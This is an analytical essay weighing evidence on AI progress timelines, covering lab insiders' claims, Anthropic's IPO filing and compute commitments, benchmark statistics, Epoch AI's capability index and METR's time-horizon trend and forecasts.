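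*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Mills also wrote that the unreleased models had yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so as of 24 November 2026 they were not yet a "country of geniuses".

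The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" has no number attached, so nobody can place these models on a chart. Alarmed employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some of them want their employers to stop training new models, which would cost them money, so they are not simply promoting the product. A mathematician at Anthropic also used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and anyone can inspect the result. Proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's own examples of what powerful AI could do. But mathematics is a verifiable task, so the proof mainly supports the part of his forecast in which he was already most confident.

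*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a risk warning that Anthropic added on 2 November to its application to sell shares to the public. Based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, the company wrote that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This statement is much more specific than an interview remark, and it appears in a legal document. It is still a warning about what may happen, and it concerns the speed of research rather than the arrival of powerful AI.

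It seems reasonable to trust people with access to a lab's unreleased models a good deal about the next model, and only slightly more than other informed people about the one after that. Developers can see in an unreleased model what customers may be using some months later. It is a much weaker guide to models that nobody has trained yet, and a forecast for 2028 depends on those. Lab leaders with similar access also disagree with each other. Hassabis can see Google DeepMind's unreleased models, and he still thinks one or two ingredients may be missing.

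But private information could become more important. Mills reports that people in both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, public test results will fall further behind the companies' best models, and a trend fitted to released models will show a slowdown that has not happened.

### What lab leaders gain and lose by naming an early date

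An early date helps a company raise money, because investors who expect a country of geniuses in two years will pay more for a share than those who expect a good programming tool. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in a base offering of about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, lists existing shareholders as sellers too, so a high price benefited them directly.

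Early dates also help with recruitment, because many researchers want to work where they expect major advances soon. They strengthen the case for political proposals too. Amodei published his June 2026 essay alongside an Anthropic proposal for laws on testing frontier models, which the company promised to support with substantial funding. He argued that policy was at least a year behind the technology. If powerful AI were fifteen years away, Congress could reasonably wait. He may be sincere, since someone who believed the early date would also want the laws.

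Lab leaders also have reasons to be cautious. US law makes a company liable to investors for false or misleading statements of material fact in a registration statement, and the usual legal protection for forward-looking statements does not cover an initial public offering. Amodei's credibility is also valuable to the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks, along with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. A company that describes its product as more powerful than any nation's scientists also gives the government a reason to take control of it.

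In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company tried to sound as normal as possible and played down the danger. He also concludes that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI. But lawyers include even remote risks in a prospectus, because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary warning does little harm. The sentence about imminent acceleration is therefore good evidence that people inside Anthropic consider it a serious possibility, but weaker evidence that they expect it.

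Missing a date probably has milder consequences than it should. Amodei hedges most of his dates in ways that would let him say he was never wrong. A special class of share also gives him and his six co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so angry investors could not easily outvote them.

We learn less from a claim when the speaker has an incentive to make it, though the claim may still be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive within two years, and a lab leader then announces that it will. If the leader would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the reader's probability should rise to only 27%. If the leader would say it just 10% of the time when it was false, the reader's probability should rise to 69%. A speaker with that lower rate of false announcements might be a rival, or a sceptic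 who has changed his mind after seeing an unreleased model. Sceptics have incentives too, especially those who have built a reputation on saying that AI is overrated.

### Compute purchases as evidence of belief

A developer's spending could be better evidence of what it expects than its public statements, because a company that buys too much compute can go bankrupt. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why, if Anthropic really expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years, it was not buying as much compute as it could.

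Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic committed itself to $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. He said the world could not produce $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and that buying that much would bankrupt Anthropic if the country of geniuses came a year later, in mid-2028.

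Amodei's answer is consistent with his forecast, because he called one to three years a hunch with about even odds, and nobody should stake a company on one that could easily be off by a year. Patel objected that AI systems that really were geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars even if cautious customers refused to hire them, because they could found their own companies or do AI research. He thought Anthropic's plans looked like those of someone who expected AI to earn trillions in about ten years. Amodei disagreed and predicted trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

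At that time Anthropic was a modest spender. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared its plan to put $50 billion into American data centres with what larger companies intended to invest in 2026 alone: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. However, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, in the filing of 2 November. Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion.

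Because the payments are spread out to 2045, this is a smaller bet than the one Amodei had refused to make. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest of the $900.9 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, which is about the size of the first year's bill. If the $451.6 billion includes that first year, the average afterwards is about $117 billion a year until 2030. Anthropic could pay that without a country of geniuses if its revenue doubled and its other costs stayed moderate. It is also less than an eighth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei said he could not risk.

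The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the first year's bill. Its revenue had grown almost as fast as in the projection that Amodei treated as too dangerous to rely on. Another quarter of growth at the third quarter's 47% would bring annualized revenue to about $100 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter partly because it spent $5 billion on expensive compute at short notice, which suggests it had bought too little in advance.

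The commitments are still a serious risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much compute it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. However, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, carries conditions or termination rights.

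Other companies share the risk, which makes the total a poorer measure of what Anthropic believes. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that this capacity is on other companies' balance sheets, and that they can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay. If Anthropic failed, its landlords and lenders would lose a great deal. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) finds some of the same names among its suppliers, shareholders and lenders. A supplier that invests in its own customer may get some of the money back as sales, so its investment is not independent evidence of confidence in the forecast.

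The purchases show that Anthropic expects demand for AI to stay very high for years, but not whether it expects that demand to come from a country of geniuses or from much better versions of today's tools. A lease that runs to 2045 is consistent with either. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic decides how much to commit by planning around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he thinks the company has about a 90% chance of beating. If Anthropic still follows that rule, its commitments reflect his pessimistic case for revenue and would change little whether he expected powerful AI in 2027 or 2032.

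## What the AI Index and combined benchmark scores support

Test scores, such as those in Stanford's AI Index, measure AI models directly, whereas public statements and computer leases are indirect evidence of AI progress. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) dates the project to 2017. The ninth edition, from April 2026, covers AI's capabilities and economic effects, research, responsible AI, medicine, education, policy and public opinion.

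### How Stanford compiles the index

To compare models with people, the AI Index expresses each score as a percentage of a human baseline, the score that people achieved on the same test. A value of 105% means the year's best model scored 5% higher than the human baseline.

Stanford HAI calls the index independent, though its steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. It publishes the raw data behind the charts, so readers can check the figures against the original leaderboards. Any figure that has to be exact is worth checking, since the best score on a clock-reading test is 50.1% in the chapter's highlights and 50.6% in its main text.

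Most of the scores date from early 2026, and the newest are from March. Some series end earlier; for example, the one for GAIA, a test of general assistants, ends in September 2025. By December 2026, the figures were about nine to fifteen months old.

| Test | Earlier score | Latest score in the 2026 edition | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | About 60% of the human baseline, 2024 | Close to 100% of the baseline, 2025 | 100% by definition |
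| OSWorld (using a computer) | About 12% | 66.3% | About 72% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | Under 10%, 2024 | 38.3%, 2025 | None given |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | Near 0%, 2024 | 31.3%, end of 2025 | None given |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points, 2024 | 35 of 42 points, 2025 | None given; 35 points earned a gold medal |
| ClockBench (reading analog clocks) | None given | 50.1%, March 2026 | 90.1% |

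The SWE-bench Verified result is the easiest to misread, because "close to 100%" is a share of the human baseline rather than of the tasks. In each task, the model gets a codebase and a description of a real bug, and has to produce a working fix. According to Stanford HAI, the leading model in February 2026, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8% of the tasks.

OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs. The human baseline comes from computer science students, who took a median of about two minutes per task. A model that matched them would do short computer chores as reliably as a student, which is far below the standard in Amodei's definition of powerful AI.

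The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is out of date. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the rise.

AI has progressed even further in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems needed experts to translate the Olympiad problems into a formal language, and then needed days of computation. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language within the contest's four and a half hours. Stanford HAI still judged leading models well below top human contestants at writing rigorous proofs. But in July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

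The clock test has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes. The models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three hours. Random guessing on a twelve-hour dial would give a median error of three hours. Stanford HAI also describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles, but the improvement did not extend to real photographs or to clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

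Someone who can't read a clock is unlikely to win an Olympiad medal, but a model that can't read one may still win. Success at a task people find hard is therefore weak evidence that a model can do tasks people find easy. Amodei's forecast requires superiority only in "most relevant fields", so poor clock-reading does not refute it, but such failures do show why a few impressive scores can't establish general expertise.

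### Why a percentage cannot keep rising in a straight line

The best OSWorld score rose by about 54 percentage points in a year, to about 66%. It can't rise that much again because the maximum is 100%.

Forecasters can avoid this by converting percentages to odds, which have no upper limit. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a score of 12% means odds of 12 to 88, or 0.14. A score of 66% means odds of 1.9, about 14 times as high. Another 14-fold increase would bring the odds to about 27, or a score of roughly 96%.

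Between the same two scores, the odds of success rose by a factor of 14, the success rate rose by a factor of 5.5, and the failure rate fell by a factor of 2.6. All three numbers are correct, but none of them measures general skill with a computer, so the factor of 14 does not mean that the models became 14 times as capable. The students' odds of success were about 2.6, so the best model needed to raise its own odds by only another third to match them. Two scores give only one growth rate and no way to check whether it is steady, so we don't know whether the odds will keep multiplying by 14 each year.

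### Saturated tests, faulty questions and leaked answers

Saturation makes progress look slower than it is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score reached 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for human experts, so even a perfect model could score only seven points higher. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93% in early 2026, which is only about three challenges short of a perfect score.

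Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but these make progress look faster than it is. A new test is most useful if current models fail it and later ones might pass, and a score that starts near zero can only rise. Steep curves therefore partly reflect which tests people chose to write and keep using.

Some questions are also faulty. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and its developers may think it has hit a limit. Stanford HAI, citing a review by Truong and colleagues (2025), reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The 42% probably describes only questions that the researchers' method had flagged, because the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. The share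 in the whole test could be much smaller.

Leaked test questions raise a model's scores without improving its abilities. Companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a test and its answers. In 2025 critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test data and of using special versions of the model to climb leaderboards, and Meta disputed this. MathArena reduces the risk by testing models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place.

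Companies can also improve their results by choosing what to publish. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard where random error is typically 10 points, and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. A difference of that size matters on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026, the best models from the first- and fourth-ranked companies were only 22 points apart, so voters would prefer the first to the fourth about 53% of the time.

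Epoch AI accepts that companies may also leave out tests on which their models did badly. To limit the effect on its capability index, it runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike.

### How the capability index puts models on one scale

The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and relates them to the score by a logistic formula:

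score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the score approaches 100% without reaching it. The logarithm of the odds equals a(C − D), so each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds on a given test by the same factor.

In the earlier example of three models linked by overlapping tests, A scores 50% and B 90% on an easy test, while B scores 20% and C 60% on a hard one. Setting both slopes to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

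1. Place A at 0. Because A scores 50% on the easy test, that test's difficulty is also 0.
2. B's odds on the easy test are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so B's capability is 2.2.
3. B's odds on the hard test are 1 to 4, whose logarithm is −1.4. The hard test is therefore 1.4 units above B, at 3.6.
4. C's odds on the hard test are 3 to 2, whose logarithm is 0.4. That places C at 4.0.

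The formula now predicts scores that nobody has measured, about 98% for C on the easy test and about 3% for A on the hard one. A chain of such overlaps can link models released years apart, even if every early test is now too easy to separate the newest models.

The paper uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It estimates the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that come closest to reproducing those scores. The estimates don't use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend in the results was not assumed.

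The slope shows how sharply a test separates models. Epoch AI's example is two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150 on the current index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A fourteenfold increase in odds would require about 33 index points on a test with WeirdML's slope, but only about 13 on one with ARC-AGI's. This is another reason OSWorld's factor of 14 is not enough to determine how much the models improved.

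The estimates are poor when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Near 50%, one extra percentage point barely changes the logarithm of the odds, but going from 1% to 2% changes it about 17 times as much. A few lucky answers can therefore greatly change the estimated difficulty of a very hard new test. The researchers think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them.

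A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These help in assessing Amodei's requirement of "most relevant fields", but few comparable tests exist for other skills he names, such as writing extremely good novels.

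### The trend and its projection to 2028

On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is about the difference between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends this line to about 4.4 in October 2028. Uncertainty in the yearly rate alone would give a range of about 4.0 to 4.7. The paper also converts the projection to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The score looks fairly precise, but the time horizon interval spans a factor of more than eleven because a small difference in score corresponds to a large ratio in task length.

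Epoch AI has since changed the scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models were 0.84 units apart on the old scale, so one old unit is about 24 new points. On the new scale, the trend is about 13 points a year and the projection for October 2028 is about 192.

We can already compare part of that projection with actual scores. In late 2025 the best score was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the data that accompany Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. ProPakistani, a news site, reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The paper's projected score for that month was only about 167, so progress was roughly half a year ahead of the projection.

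Much of that lead comes from one jump of 13 points between June and November, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the whole index to add models and tests. But separate evidence also suggests a faster pace. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. A gain of 8 points every four months would be 24 points a year. The AI Index's scores for software repair, computer use and clock-reading are therefore probably too low for the best models of December 2026.

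Rankings deserve little weight when the scores are close. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 scored 152, with an interval from 149 to 157, so the data did not show which was better. ProPakistani's report that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro was based on a one-point difference.

### Whether progress has accelerated

Stanford HAI lists among its main findings that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". The benchmark figure it gives in support is the one-year rise on SWE-bench Verified. That rise shows how fast scores improved over the year, but showing acceleration requires comparing the rate of improvement across at least two periods.

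*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes such a comparison. The researchers fit two straight lines that meet at a computer-chosen breakpoint, and report an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. In tests on artificial data, the method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where the speed hadn't changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

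A false alarm rate that high makes an alarm weak evidence. Suppose the method detects every real doubling in the speed of progress, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that one has recently happened. An alarm should raise that probability to only about 53%.

On the real data, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024. The rate rose from 0.35 units a year before it to 0.69 afterwards, a factor of 1.95, which is just short of the researchers' threshold. An increase this close to doubling is still interesting, but the method produces too many false alarms to establish on its own that progress sped up.

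Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each predicted the later part. The series were the capability index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Progress had sped up in the first three. The best description was one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

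WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three series that did speed up mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. So progress has probably accelerated in those subjects. We know much less about work that is hard to check, which is also where Amodei has the most doubts.

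### Whether capability has a unit

A claim of exponential growth needs a quantity measured in equal units. Amodei's steps from high school student to professional are not equal units, and test scores have a similar weakness. A model that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 60%, but nobody knows how much more of the underlying ability it has.

The capability index has the same problem, because the size of its units depends on the formula the researcher chooses. Under the logistic curve, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts 1.8 times as much as one from 50% to 60%. Statisticians sometimes use a different S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, which looks almost the same on a chart. Under that curve, the same improvement counts only 1.4 times as much.

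METR's time horizons have a real unit, human working time, but it measures task length rather than capability. If capability were proportional to task length, every doubling would add as much capability as the whole previous history of AI, which seems a strange way to describe the difference between two successive models.

Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the choice of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well. On the paper's conversion, the steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

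The lack of a unit also weakens the evidence for acceleration. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If these newer tests separate such models more sharply than older tests did, the combined score could start rising faster without a matching change in general ability. The formula allows tests to have different slopes, but it assumes that they all follow the same basic curve.

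Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. This is how Epoch AI intends the scale to be read, but it doesn't prove that the units are equal.

Many forecasts do not need a unit of capability. For example, the date when a model first solves 90% of OSWorld's tasks is the same whether we chart the scores as percentages, odds or index points. The choice of scale affects which trend looks straight, but forecasters can test each scale on past data and keep the one that predicts best. The capability index does reasonably well by this standard. In the paper, a conversion from index scores to time horizons fitted on about 60% of METR's models also predicted the time horizons of the remaining 40% well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit.

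This reply is convincing when the target has a known place on the scale, as 90% on OSWorld does. Nobody knows what index score corresponds to outdoing Nobel laureates in most fields, so we cannot predict when AI will reach that level by extending the line. The reply also doesn't support claims about the size of progress. Globaia, for example, says that AI capability is accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. The index cannot support that comparison because it has no score for electricity or the steam engine.

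### What these data support

Readers can reasonably infer the following:

- **Direction:** The best models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026 on tests of software repair, computer use, academic questions and mathematics.
- **Broad ranking:** A model 20 points higher on the capability index is almost certainly better across the kinds of task the index covers.
- **Speed on given tasks:** The best OSWorld score went from about 12% to 66% in a year, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam went from under 10% to 74% in about two years.
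- **Faster progress in some subjects:** Improvement in programming and mathematics probably sped up in 2024.
- **Near-term expectations:** Scores on similar tests that are not yet saturated will probably keep rising over the next several months.

The same data do not support these inferences:

- **A date for expert-level AI in all fields:** No score on any of these scales marks that level.
- **A multiple of capability:** Neither OSWorld's factor of 14 nor a doubled time horizon means that a model is 14 times or twice as capable.
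- **A winner among close rivals:** Differences of one or two index points are smaller than the error.
- **Acceleration in every kind of work:** The evidence comes mostly from tasks whose results a computer can check.
- **Ability to do a whole job:** Matching people on a benchmark shows that a model can do those tasks under those conditions.

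## Fitting a time-horizon trend and extending it

METR's time horizon is measured in units of time and, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling, since tasks can always be longer. These two properties make it the easiest published trend to extend to a future date, although nearly all the tasks used to measure it are in software.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, explains why METR chose to measure task length. AI agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many together. At the time, they could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

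### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has five steps:

1. METR times human professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as its length, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. If METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.
2. A model with suitable tools attempts each task, usually six or eight times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
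3. METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.
5. To get the doubling time, METR does this for many models and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their 50% horizons, plotted against release dates.

The curve in the third step is logistic, like the one behind the capability index:

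p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling the task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 1.5. The model would have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task and an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task. For someone who needs it to succeed four times out of five, suitable tasks would be those that take about an hour or less.

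The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended, as people often assume. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent might therefore finish a 12-hour task in three hours. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each do one.

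A model can succeed reliably on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail reliably on others. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which kinds of task the model is good at can therefore get a success rate much higher than 50%.

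The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knows the code would be faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do 12 hours of that person's work.

### How the measured trend has changed

METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, compares the old collection of 170 tasks with the new one of 228.

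| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old collection | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Old collection | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| New collection | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Old collection | 2024 onwards | 109 days | None given |
| New collection | 2024 onwards | 89 days | None given |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth mainly because METR changed the tasks. On the new collection, the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two collections measure slightly different things.

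The choice of starting year matters even more. On the new tasks, the doubling time is about three months if the line starts in 2024 and more than four if it starts in 2023. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw the same pattern on the old tasks, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a jump to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was possible, but concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A later start makes the estimate more current but bases it on fewer models, so one unusual model can tilt the line.

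By early 2026 the collection had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the other 26. None was longer than 30 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the chart could no longer show how much better one model was than another above that level.

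METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covered the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment, where models still trailed people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

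The original headline doubling time was seven months, but both news articles give the figure on the original chart as about four months, which makes the trend look almost unchanged. Four months is close to the doubling time that METR calculated in January 2026 for models since 2023. Anyone comparing two doubling times should check that they cover the same years and tasks.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

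Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, forecast on 14 January 2026 how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. She later explained her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend to the end of 2026 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

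Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. If the horizon starts at 5 hours and doubles every d months, it reaches 5 × 2^(13/d) hours by the end of 2026. The last column of the table starts instead from Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-hour horizon and about ten and a half months left in 2026.

| Doubling time | End of 2026, starting from 5 hours | End of 2026, starting from 12 hours |
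|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | 34 hours |
| 4 months | 48 hours | 74 hours |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours | 91 hours |

Cotra's median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months, and her 80th percentile to 4.3 months. Two weeks later, METR published the new collection's doubling time of 131 days, which is also 4.3 months. METR's central estimate now implied what had been her optimistic case, before any new model had come out.

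Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after its predecessor, with a horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her January forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 by then requires a doubling time of about 3.4 months.

She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks persuaded her. The collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, though they had unusually precise specifications.

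If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, that matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, with six weeks of the year left. Her January median was too low, though not absurdly so. Her March guess now looks too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current pace. That guess could still prove right if a newer model is far enough ahead.

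A four-month doubling time starting from five hours also predicts a horizon of 40 hours in late November. If we start from 12 hours in February, the same result implies a doubling time of about five and a half months, considerably longer than the reported 3.6. METR changed the tasks in between, so these comparisons are rough, but one likely explanation is that the 12-hour estimate was too high. The fitted line is a better starting point for a forecast than a single reading with such a wide interval, because it averages measurement errors across many models.

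### How large the errors are

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated how much its time horizons would change if it had made other reasonable choices. The table gives the results for recent models.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the collection | Often a factor of two either way | Also large |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
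| Uncertain human times | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | About 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5% to 10%; 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of error. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks and range in length from one second to more than 20 hours. There are only a few at any given length, so the result depends on whether those happen to suit the model. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Its published intervals include this source of error but not the others in the table.

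The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. The formula predicts almost certain success on these, so a few failures flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

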